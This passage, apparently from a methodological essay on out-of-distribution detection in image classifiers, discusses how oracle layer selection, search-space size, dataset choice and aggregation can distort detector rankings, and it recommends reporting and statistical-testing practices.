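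| Detector | ResNet-18, red | ResNet-18, other | VGG-16, red | VGG-16, other | ViT-B/32, red | ViT-B/32, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 69.8% | 68.7% | 60.1% | 59.8% | 69.2% | 69.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 77.0% | 63.6% | 80.0% | 52.4% | 79.5% | 69.4% |
| K-nearest neighbours | 85.7% | 70.1% | 83.7% | 62.1% | 82.2% | 70.3% |

Red ink was easier to detect in every case, but the difference was large only for the two feature-based detectors. Averaged over the ink and colour-chart benchmarks with ResNet-18, AUROC was 7.1 points lower on dissimilar artefacts for feature-based detectors and 1.5 points lower for confidence-based ones. The drops for individual feature-based detectors ranged from 1.5 to 15.8 points.

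Two further experiments strengthen the evidence that colour caused the difference. In the first, Anthony and colleagues recoloured the charts. Painting the red, orange and yellow charts black lowered the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from 96.71% to 93.77%. Giving the other charts the average colour of a lesion raised it from 95.40% to 96.11%.

In the second experiment, they changed the brightness of the region that mattered to the classifier. They first trained a network to recognise enlarged hearts, which look bright on X-rays, and added small squares to the test images. Mahalanobis distance detected bright squares better than dark ones, by an average of 6.31%. They then darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks, and the detector did better on dark squares by 4.28%.

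### What the reported drops mean

Anthony and colleagues present their work as a search for biases in OOD detection, and oracle selection suits that purpose. If the study had used only one layer, a critic could object that a better layer would have detected black ink just as well as red. Choosing the best layer for each colour answers that objection, because dissimilar ink remained harder to detect even with its best layer.

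However, each drop is a difference between two separately chosen maxima, so it may not describe any detector that someone could deploy. Let $r(c)$ and $d(c)$ be the AUROC of configuration $c$ on similar and dissimilar artefacts, and let $c_r$ and $c_d$ be the best configurations for each. The reported drop is $r(c_r) - d(c_d)$, and it always lies between the drops of these two configurations:

$$r(c_d) - d(c_d) \;\le\; r(c_r) - d(c_d) \;\le\; r(c_r) - d(c_r).$$

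For example, suppose one layer has an AUROC of 85% on red ink and 60% on black ink, while another has 70% and 75%. Reporting only the best result for each color gives a drop of $85 - 75 = 10$ points. This understates the problem at the first layer, where AUROC drops by 25 points, and suggests a problem that doesn't exist at the second, where AUROC is five points higher on black ink than on red.

Luck may also increase the reported drop on ink, because the red group has 22 images and the others have 2,342 in total. Scores on a smaller group are noisier, so the best score across layers tends to be further above the true value. If all 66 layers are equally good, with a standard error of 5.7 points and a correlation of 0.9 between layers, picking the best one is expected to add about 4 points on red ink. On the other colours it is expected to add about half a point. The reported drop for Mahalanobis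 distance on ResNet-18 was 13.3 points, so luck could explain part of it but probably not all.

Luck probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, since detectors with more configurations don't always show larger drops. On ink, the feature-based detector TAPUUD dropped by 13.8 points with a single configuration, while WeiPer dropped by 0.8 points with 324.

Anthony and colleagues also ran a significance test that avoids comparing two maxima. They chose one layer of a ResNet-18 using the full OOD set, then compared red ink with green, the easiest of the dissimilar colours, at that layer. Over 25 seeds, the difference had a p-value of about 0.000003. This is strong evidence that the difference would recur with new training runs, but weaker evidence that it would recur with new photographs, because every run used the same 22 red and 22 green images. The recoloured charts and the X-ray experiment,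 which had 1,282 OOD images, are better evidence that the effect is general.

The paper's remedy also has a selection problem. Removing the five directions most sensitive to colour raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance on dissimilar ink from 63.6% to 75.8%. The directions were found on the colour charts and the remedy was tested on ink, which is a fair test of whether the directions transfer. But the paper uses five directions, which was the best of the four values tried. Removing two gave an AUROC of 67.0%, and removing ten gave 59.4%. A user who had to choose the number without seeing these results might have gained much less, or made the detector worse.

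### Why the results are not a ranking

On dissimilar ink, k-nearest neighbours beat maximum softmax probability by 1.4 points on ResNet-18, 2.3 on VGG-16 and 1.3 on ViT-B/32. But k-nearest neighbours had hundreds of configurations on each network, while maximum softmax probability had one, and each result comes from the configuration that did best on that group of colours. A user who chose the layer using other data could easily lose a lead of one or two points, so these results don't establish which detector is the better choice for deployment.

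Oracle results are more useful when the favoured detector loses. Mahalanobis distance scored 63.6% on the same images with ResNet-18, about five points below maximum softmax probability, even though the researchers used the test data to pick the best of 66 layers. On VGG-16 it was seven points behind. An oracle result is an upper limit for the configurations tried, so a detector that loses with oracle selection would not be expected to win when validation data is used to choose among the same configurations.

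Readers would benefit from knowing how a typical configuration performs. The main text of the paper by Anthony and colleagues refers them to the supplement for the variance across settings, but the supplement shows this only for Mahalanobis distance, in the curve of AUROC by layer. The intervals in its tables measure variation between seeds after the best configuration has been chosen, so they don't show whether k-nearest neighbours reaches 70% with most of its 330 configurations or with only a few.

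### How a common standard changed results in a related field

Research on domain generalization faced a similar problem. It aims to train a model on several kinds of data, such as photographs and paintings, so that the model also works on a kind absent from training, such as sketches. Researchers had proposed many special training methods for this, but *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) pointed out that inconsistent datasets, architectures and selection criteria made the published results hard to compare.

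"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" introduced DomainBed, a shared test system with seven datasets, nine baseline algorithms and three selection criteria. Ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the training data, performed as well as the state of the art on all the datasets when carefully implemented. The advantages that earlier papers had reported for special methods largely disappeared when the methods were compared under the same conditions.

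This result doesn't show how much of the earlier advantage came from oracle selection, because careful implementation involves more than choosing settings. The result may also reflect better tuning of ordinary training. For OOD detectors, the equivalent precaution is to put as much effort into simple detectors as into new ones. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argue that a domain generalization algorithm is incomplete without a strategy for choosing its settings. Cawley and Talbot reached a similar conclusion ten years earlier.

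*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) describes DomainBed's rules, under which researchers should label oracle results as such and specify how they limit access to the test data. The paper accepts the need for such rules but argues that they can make good methods look bad. In its experiments, versions of a model with high validation accuracy often did poorly on the test data. The paper suggests that misleading patterns in the validation data lead researchers to choose the wrong version, and that this accounts for much of the fall in performance under DomainBed.

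The objection applies to OOD detection too. Detector B in the earlier example has a layer that reaches 90% on each OOD set, so its activations contain useful information, even if using the validation data to choose a layer results in the wrong choice. That is a good reason to look for better validation data or a better way to combine layers. Until someone finds one, a user who needs a detector for both kinds of image is better off with A.

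## Ranking many detectors and reporting the results

A search gives researchers a score for every configuration on every dataset, and most papers reduce these to one number per detector. Reporting three numbers per detector, one each for default settings, validation selection and oracle selection, lets readers see how much a detector's rank depends on the selection rule.

### What to publish for each detector

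The next two tables are a template for such a report, with invented numbers. The first gives average AUROC over four OOD test sets. The oracle column uses one configuration per detector for all four sets, so a detector can't score higher by switching settings between them.

| Detector | Configurations tried | Default | Validation | Oracle | Middle half of configurations | Settings chosen on validation data |
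|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | – | none |
| ReAct | 6 | 82.0% | 82.5% | 83.0% | 80.5–82.5% | 90th percentile |
| Mahalanobis distance | 66 | 71.0% | 79.0% | 88.0% | 66–77% | layer 31 |
| K-nearest neighbours | 330 | 81.0% | 84.0% | 85.5% | 78–83% | layer 60, $k=10$ |

The second table breaks down the validation column by dataset.

| Detector | Near-OOD 1 | Near-OOD 2 | Far-OOD 1 | Far-OOD 2 |
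|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 74% | 76% | 84% | 86% |
| ReAct | 74% | 77% | 88% | 91% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 62% | 68% | 91% | 95% |
| K-nearest neighbours | 78% | 80% | 88% | 90% |

The ranking should use the validation column, because it is the closest to what a user would get. Mahalanobis distance comes last in that column but first under oracle selection. This nine-point gap means the detector is hard to tune, because a much better layer exists but tuning on the validation data did not select it. The validation data may have been too few or too unlike the test data, and part of the gap may be luck in the oracle score. A small gap means only that tuning works about as well as it can. For example, maximum softmax probability has no gap but still trails k-nearest neighbours by four points.

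The gap between the default and validation columns is how much a user gains by tuning. It is half a point for ReAct, so a user without OOD examples loses little, but eight points for Mahalanobis distance. Tuning can also hurt performance, as it did for the one-class support vector machine of Soenen and colleagues.

The scores of the middle half of configurations show how much performance a careless or unlucky choice would lose. With Mahalanobis distance, the middle half of layers score between 66% and 77%, so most choices of layer do worse than maximum softmax probability.

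The report should also list every value tried for each setting, the search method and the computing time. It should give FPR95 and specify which class is positive. The scores of all configurations can go in a file, which in this example would hold 8,060 numbers (403 configurations × four OOD sets × five trained networks). Readers can then apply a different selection rule without rerunning anything.

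### What an interval over training seeds covers

A measured AUROC depends on the training run, the test images, the OOD datasets and the choice of configuration, but papers often vary only the training run.

| Source of variation | Does an interval over seeds cover it? | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | Yes | Train several networks |
| Test images | No, if every network faces the same images | Resample the ID and OOD images |
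| Choice of OOD datasets | No | Add datasets, or leave out one at a time |
| Configuration | Only if researchers repeat the selection for each network | Select again for each network |

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured several sources of variance on five prediction tasks, including image classification, language understanding and peptide binding. They varied each source of randomness in training separately, 200 times. Drawing a new sample of the data changed the results most, and the network's starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance. Repeating the whole hyperparameter search, with up to 200 trials per search, caused about as much variance on average as the starting weights.

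They also explain why more seeds soon stop helping. Suppose a single result has variance $V$, and any two runs that share data and settings have a correlation of $\rho$. The average of $k$ runs then has variance

$$\frac{V}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V.$$

The first term shrinks as $k$ grows, but the second approaches $\rho V$. The mean of $k$ independent runs would have variance $V/k$, so averaging any number of correlated runs reduces the variance no more than averaging $1/\rho$ independent ones. When Bouthillier and colleagues varied only the starting weights, 100 runs were equivalent to about two independent ones on the most favourable task, so $\rho$ was about 0.5.

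Varying everything except the settings did much better with no extra compute. On some tasks it came close to the precision of fully independent runs, and 100 runs took 21 hours instead of 1,070. These tasks did not include OOD detection, so the proportions may differ there. Repeating the search also takes far less compute for most post-hoc detectors, because they can reuse cached activations.

Mondal and colleagues found that tuning on a different OOD dataset can change the ranking, so the validation data are another source of variation. An interval covers this variation only if researchers repeat the tuning with several validation sets.

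One detector can also be reliably better than another even when their separate error bars overlap. In results on a full-spectrum version of ImageNet-200, *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025) gives a near-OOD FPR95 of 84.19 ± 0.21% for maximum softmax probability and 84.33 ± 0.31% for the relative version of Mahalanobis distance. The gap is smaller than either margin, but the difference could still be reliable. Suppose detector A scores 80%, 82% and 84% on three networks and detector B scores 79%, 81% and 83%. Both have a standard deviation of two points, yet A scores exactly one point higher on every network. Researchers should therefore compute the difference on each network and give an interval for it. They can do the same for test images by resampling them and computing the difference between the two AUROCs on each resample.

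Three networks are still very few. If two detectors are equally good, one of them will win on all three a quarter of the time. Bouthillier and colleagues suggest estimating the probability that detector A beats detector B in a single paired run, and preferring A only if this probability is reliably above 50% and could plausibly exceed 75%. For example, winning on 20 of 25 networks gives an estimate of 80% and an interval of roughly 64% to 96%, which meets both conditions.

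In their simulations, this rule wrongly picked a winner about 5% of the time and missed about 30% of the meaningful differences. Comparing the difference in averages with a fixed threshold, set to match typical published improvements, missed about 90% of them.

### Four ways to combine results across datasets

Once each detector has a score on every OOD dataset, researchers usually want a single ranking. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives results for ten established detectors on OpenOOD's five ImageNet test sets. The table ranks them in several ways, and its mean ranks and wins compare only these ten. The maximum logit detector uses the largest logit as its score, temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant before the softmax, and OpenMax measures how far an input's logits are from those typical of each class.

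| Detector | Mean AUROC | Mean rank | Lowest AUROC | Datasets won | Mean FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 87.15% | 1.4 | 73.03% | 3 | 42.46% |
| ViM | 84.44% | 5.2 | 65.54% | 1 | 43.34% |
| Maximum logit | 84.33% | 3.9 | 72.51% | 0 | 50.06% |
| Energy score | 84.03% | 5.0 | 72.08% | 0 | 50.46% |
| ODIN | 83.58% | 5.7 | 71.74% | 0 | 55.38% |
| OpenMax | 83.46% | 6.2 | 71.37% | 0 | 48.22% |
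| Temperature scaling | 83.39% | 5.4 | 72.87% | 0 | 53.79% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 82.63% | 6.4 | 71.77% | 1 | 50.56% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 81.55% | 7.2 | 72.09% | 0 | 57.14% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 66.72% | 8.6 | 48.50% | 0 | 71.93% |

ReAct ranks first in every column. ViM is second by mean AUROC, fourth by mean rank and ninth by its lowest AUROC. Comparing ViM with maximum logit on each dataset shows why its position changes.

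| OOD dataset | ViM | Maximum logit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 65.54% | 72.51% | −6.97 |
| NINCO | 78.63% | 80.41% | −1.78 |
| iNaturalist | 89.56% | 91.17% | −1.61 |
| Textures | 97.97% | 88.39% | +9.58 |
| OpenImage-O | 90.50% | 89.17% | +1.33 |
| Mean | 84.44% | 84.33% | +0.11 |

Maximum logit beats ViM on three of the five datasets, so if we rank only these two, its mean rank is 1.4 and ViM's is 1.6. ViM still has the higher mean AUROC, because it leads by a total of 10.91 points on the other two datasets, mainly on Textures, and trails by a total of 10.36 on the three it loses.

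**Mean AUROC**, when all the OOD datasets share the same ID test images, equals the AUROC on a mix of OOD inputs drawn equally often from each dataset. A user who expects a different mix can reweight the datasets. However, one dataset can decide the ranking if the detectors' AUROCs differ widely on it, as they do on Textures here.

**Mean rank** limits the influence of any one dataset but ignores the size of each difference. A lead of 0.01 points counts as much as a lead of ten points if no other detector scores in between. A detector's mean rank also depends on which others are included in the comparison. Temperature scaling beats ViM on three of the five datasets, but ViM has the better mean rank among the ten detectors, 5.2 against 5.4. Removing the other eight would reverse the order of these two without changing their scores.

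**The worst case** suits users who can't predict what inputs they will meet. But all ten detectors have their lowest AUROC on SSB-hard, so this column ranks them on SSB-hard alone. An alternative is to measure how far each detector falls behind the best one on each dataset, and rank by the largest gap. ViM then comes second with a largest gap of 7.5 points, compared with 9.6 for maximum logit.

Counting **wins** is easy to understand but discards the most information. Maximum logit never ranks below sixth but has no wins, so it scores lower than relative Mahalanobis distance, which wins once and ranks eighth or ninth on three datasets. Near-identical detectors can also split wins between them.

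For a general comparison, mean AUROC is the best main metric because users can interpret it. A paper should report the per-dataset scores next to it and, if mean rank orders the detectors differently, identify which datasets cause the disagreement.

### When the OOD datasets are few or alike

When an average covers only five datasets, one of them can determine how the methods rank. ViM's mean AUROC is 2.3 points below that of maximum logit if Textures is left out, but 1.9 points above it if SSB-hard is left out. Recomputing the average with each dataset left out in turn takes no new experiments, and a lead that holds every time is more convincing. The near-OOD groups of Zhang and colleagues contain only two datasets each, so leaving one out leaves a single result.

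Averaging over similar datasets gives one kind of OOD input extra weight. Two of the four far-OOD datasets in OpenOOD's CIFAR benchmarks, MNIST and SVHN, consist of digits. Suppose detector A has an AUROC of 95% on both digit sets and 80% on both the texture and scene sets, while detector B has 85% and 88%. A's far-OOD average is 87.5% and B's is 86.5%. If the two digit sets count as one, A's average drops to 85% and B's rises to 87%. Researchers should choose such groupings before seeing the results, so they can't pick the one that favors their own detector.

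Averaging over all datasets also gives more weight to far-OOD, which makes up four of the six CIFAR test sets and three of the five ImageNet test sets. Reporting near-OOD and far-OOD separately avoids this arbitrary weighting.

### Why AUROC and FPR95 can rank detectors differently

In the table of ten detectors, ODIN ranks fifth by mean AUROC and eighth by mean FPR95, while OpenMax ranks sixth by AUROC and third by FPR95. A small group of misplaced images can dominate FPR95 because it describes a single threshold, whereas AUROC averages over all thresholds.

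Suppose detector A scores 90% of OOD images above every ID image and the other 10% below every ID image. Detector B's ID and OOD scores follow normal distributions with equal spread and means 1.47 standard deviations apart.

| Detector | AUROC | FPR95, OOD positive | FPR95, ID positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 100% | 10% |
| B | 85% | 57% | 57% |

Detector A can catch 95% of the OOD images only if its threshold is so low that it also flags every ID image. If the threshold instead has to let 95% of ID images pass, A misses only the 10% of OOD images that it gets badly wrong. The choice of positive class can therefore change the ranking as well as the values. Papers that rank by FPR95 should state which rate their users need to hold fixed, usually the share of ID inputs that the system may reject.

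### Testing many detectors at once

If a paper compares ten detectors, it contains 45 pairs, and some differences will look convincing by chance. In 2006, Janez Demšar published an influential set of recommendations for this situation. They begin with the Friedman test, which ranks the $k$ detectors on each of $N$ datasets. If $R_j$ is the mean rank of detector $j$, the test statistic is

$$\chi_F^2 = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left(\sum_j R_j^2 - \frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right).$$

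The Friedman statistic is zero when all the mean ranks are equal. For the ten ImageNet detectors it is 18.3. If the detectors were equally good, the statistic would exceed that value only about 3% of the time, although this percentage is a rough approximation with five datasets. The test therefore suggests that the ten detectors are not all equally good, but it does not show which ones differ.

The Nemenyi test then compares the pairs. Two detectors differ significantly if their mean ranks are further apart than the critical difference,

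$$\mathrm{CD} = q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}},$$

where $q$ depends on $k$ and is 3.16 for ten detectors at the 5% level. With five datasets, the critical difference is 6.1 ranks. ReAct came first on three datasets and second on the other two, yet its lead over maximum softmax probability is only 5.8 ranks. Of the 45 pairs, only ReAct and Mahalanobis distance differ significantly. Detecting a difference of two ranks among ten detectors would take about 46 datasets.

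A critical-difference diagram shows this result by placing the detectors along a line according to their mean ranks. A bar joins detectors whose mean ranks differ by less than the critical difference. *Outlier detection in mixed-attribute data* (2025) uses one to compare 11 detectors of unusual records on 16 datasets, with a critical difference of 3.77. The paper's new detector did not differ significantly from four of its ten competitors, and there were no significant differences among those ten.

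The Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares two detectors and partly accounts for the size of each difference. It ranks the differences from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks in each direction. For ViM and maximum logit, the ranks of ViM's wins are 1 and 5, which add up to 6, and the ranks of its losses add up to 9. If the two were equally good, each sum would average 7.5. Both sums are close to that, so there is no evidence that either detector is better.

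With five datasets, this test cannot reach the 5% level, because even if one detector won on all of them, the two-sided p-value would be $2/2^5$, or 6.25%. Bouthillier and colleagues point out that machine-learning papers typically use only three to five datasets, which gives such tests very little power.

Testing every pair requires a correction for multiple comparisons. The Holm procedure sorts the $m$ p-values and compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. For 45 pairs, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.0011. A Wilcoxon test needs at least 11 datasets to produce a p-value that small.

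*Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) scores each method by how many others significantly beat it after this correction. This score is useful for OOD detectors too, since several can tie for best with a score of zero.

These tests assume that the datasets provide independent evidence, but five OOD sets tested on one network share that network and the ID images. Treating each of the 15 pairs of five datasets and three seeds as a separate dataset would lower the critical difference from 6.1 to 3.5, but the extra results would come only from more training runs, not from other kinds of OOD data.

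Wilcoxon tests also don't compare mean AUROC, so a detector that wins by a little on most datasets and loses heavily on a few can pass the test and still have the lower mean. With so few datasets, a better approach is to test each dataset separately by resampling its images, correct for the number of tests, and call a detector better only if it wins on all of them.

### A comparison under label noise from 2024

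Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, studied 20 post-hoc detectors on classifiers whose training data contained wrong labels. They trained three architectures on 22 sets of labels, with three seeds each, and kept an early and a final version of every network, which gave 396 classifiers. They summarised each detector on each classifier by its median AUROC over seven OOD datasets. A median stops one easy dataset from raising the result, but it hides failures on up to three of the seven.

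Researchers have compared detectors with the Almost Stochastic Order test, which sorts each detector's results and compares the lowest with the lowest, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on. For example, if detector A has AUROCs of 70%, 80% and 90% and detector B has 72%, 76% and 84%, A's results minus B's are −2, 4 and 6 points. The squares of these differences add up to 56, of which 4 comes from the comparison that A loses, so the violation of A's superiority is $4/56$, or about 0.07. The test adds a margin for sampling error, and a result of 0.5 or more means researchers can't call A better.

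The test makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions, but it doesn't account for which results came from the same classifier or measure whether a difference matters in practice. For example, ODIN without its input change beat maximum softmax probability with a value of 0.05, a difference that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues call statistically but not practically significant.

The paper's main results table shows each detector's best case, which is its highest AUROC over 18 classifiers for each set of labels. GRAM, which uses correlations between activations, had the highest total. On CIFAR-10 with about 40% wrong labels, its highest AUROC was 88.6%, compared with 82.5% for maximum softmax probability.

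But GRAM and the multi-layer version of Mahalanobis distance did well only on the ResNet-18, and often scored below 50% on the other two architectures. The best-case table is therefore relevant to users who can choose their network freely, but would mislead a user with a transformer. The paper describes this problem, and its plots show results for the individual classifiers, which are more informative than the table.

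### A newer comparison that reports groups of winners

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, avoid naming a single best detector. They compared 22 detectors on VGG-13 networks with three training methods and on a fine-tuned vision transformer, using four ID datasets. They sorted the OOD datasets into near, mid and far groups, using CLIP to measure how similar their images were to the ID images.

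One study's main measure reflects how many errors a system lets through as it accepts more inputs. The study ran a Friedman test for each setting, then used Conover's test to compare the mean ranks of each pair of detectors. These tests identify a "top clique", a group that includes the best-ranked detector and in which no two members differ significantly.

On average, 2.8 of the 22 detectors shared first place, or 5.0 with Holm's correction. Not finding a difference between detectors in a top group doesn't prove that they are equal, and more training runs would probably make the groups smaller.

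The choice of measure also affected the size of the top groups. In a version with 20 detectors, they averaged 2.5 members under the main measure and 4.1 under FPR95. The original winner stayed in the top group in 83% of the 48 settings. Combining mid and far OOD data also made it harder to tell detectors apart. For the vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, eight detectors tied for first on the combined data, compared with one on mid and two on far when these were tested separately.

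The tests treat some closely related results as separate. Two of the six OOD datasets are differently processed versions of LSUN scenes, and two others also consist of scenes. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also count results under two related measures separately. This probably makes some differences look more certain than they are, so the larger groups obtained with Holm's correction are safer to rely on.

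### Claims about groups of detectors

Papers often make claims about whole groups of detectors, such as that feature-based detectors beat confidence-based ones. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, for example, call distance-based detectors the most promising for noisy labels, partly because most confidence-based detectors were poor at telling misclassified ID images from OOD images. Maximum softmax probability had a median AUROC of about 50% on this task, while the four best detectors had at least 60%. But SHE, which also measures similarity in feature space, did not rank near the top, so using feature distances does not guarantee a high ranking.

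Unequal search spaces alone can create such a difference. On a ResNet-18, Anthony and colleagues tried a median of 66 configurations for feature-based detectors and 4 for confidence-based ones. If all the configurations were equally good and had independent errors, oracle selection would raise the score of a feature-based detector by 2.4 standard errors and that of a confidence-based one by 1.0. Averaging over many detectors in each group would not remove this advantage, because a typical feature-based detector has it. Averaging would, however, reduce the random error, so a significance test would be more likely to give a false positive.

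The same study shows how much a claim about a group of detectors can depend on the OOD data. The next table gives the published ResNet-18 results, averaged over 17 feature-based and 13 confidence-based detectors. Both rows use artefacts whose colours differ from those of skin lesions.

| Artefact | Feature-based | Confidence-based |
|---|---|---|
| Ink | 62.5% | 70.6% |
| Colour charts | 80.1% | 60.2% |

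Feature-based detectors are eight points behind on ink and 20 points ahead on colour charts, with the same kind of network and the same selection rule. A paper that tested only one of these artefacts would have reached opposite conclusions depending on which it chose. The ink result is stronger evidence about the groups, because the feature-based detectors lost despite their larger search spaces. Their lead on the charts is probably too large to be luck alone, but choosing layers with knowledge of the test data may have contributed to it.

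Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier removed one source of inequality by computing all feature-based scores from the penultimate layer and tuning without OOD data. On VGG-13, the energy and maximum logit scores won most often on near-OOD data, while detectors that use the geometry of the features did better as the OOD data became less similar to the in-distribution data. On the vision transformer, detectors that measure what a low-dimensional model of the features fails to reconstruct were often among the winners. Neither group was better across all of these results, and the comparison did not test feature-based detectors at earlier layers.

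A group's average score can depend on how detectors are classified. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, for example, count ViM as feature-based, but Anthony and colleagues do not. The average also depends on how many weak or near-identical detectors the group includes.

To compare groups of detectors fairly, a paper should decide in advance which detectors belong to each group and report every detector's score. It should compare the groups once with default settings and once with equal search budgets. If the feature-based detectors lead only after a search over layers, the paper should attribute the lead to the detectors and the search together.
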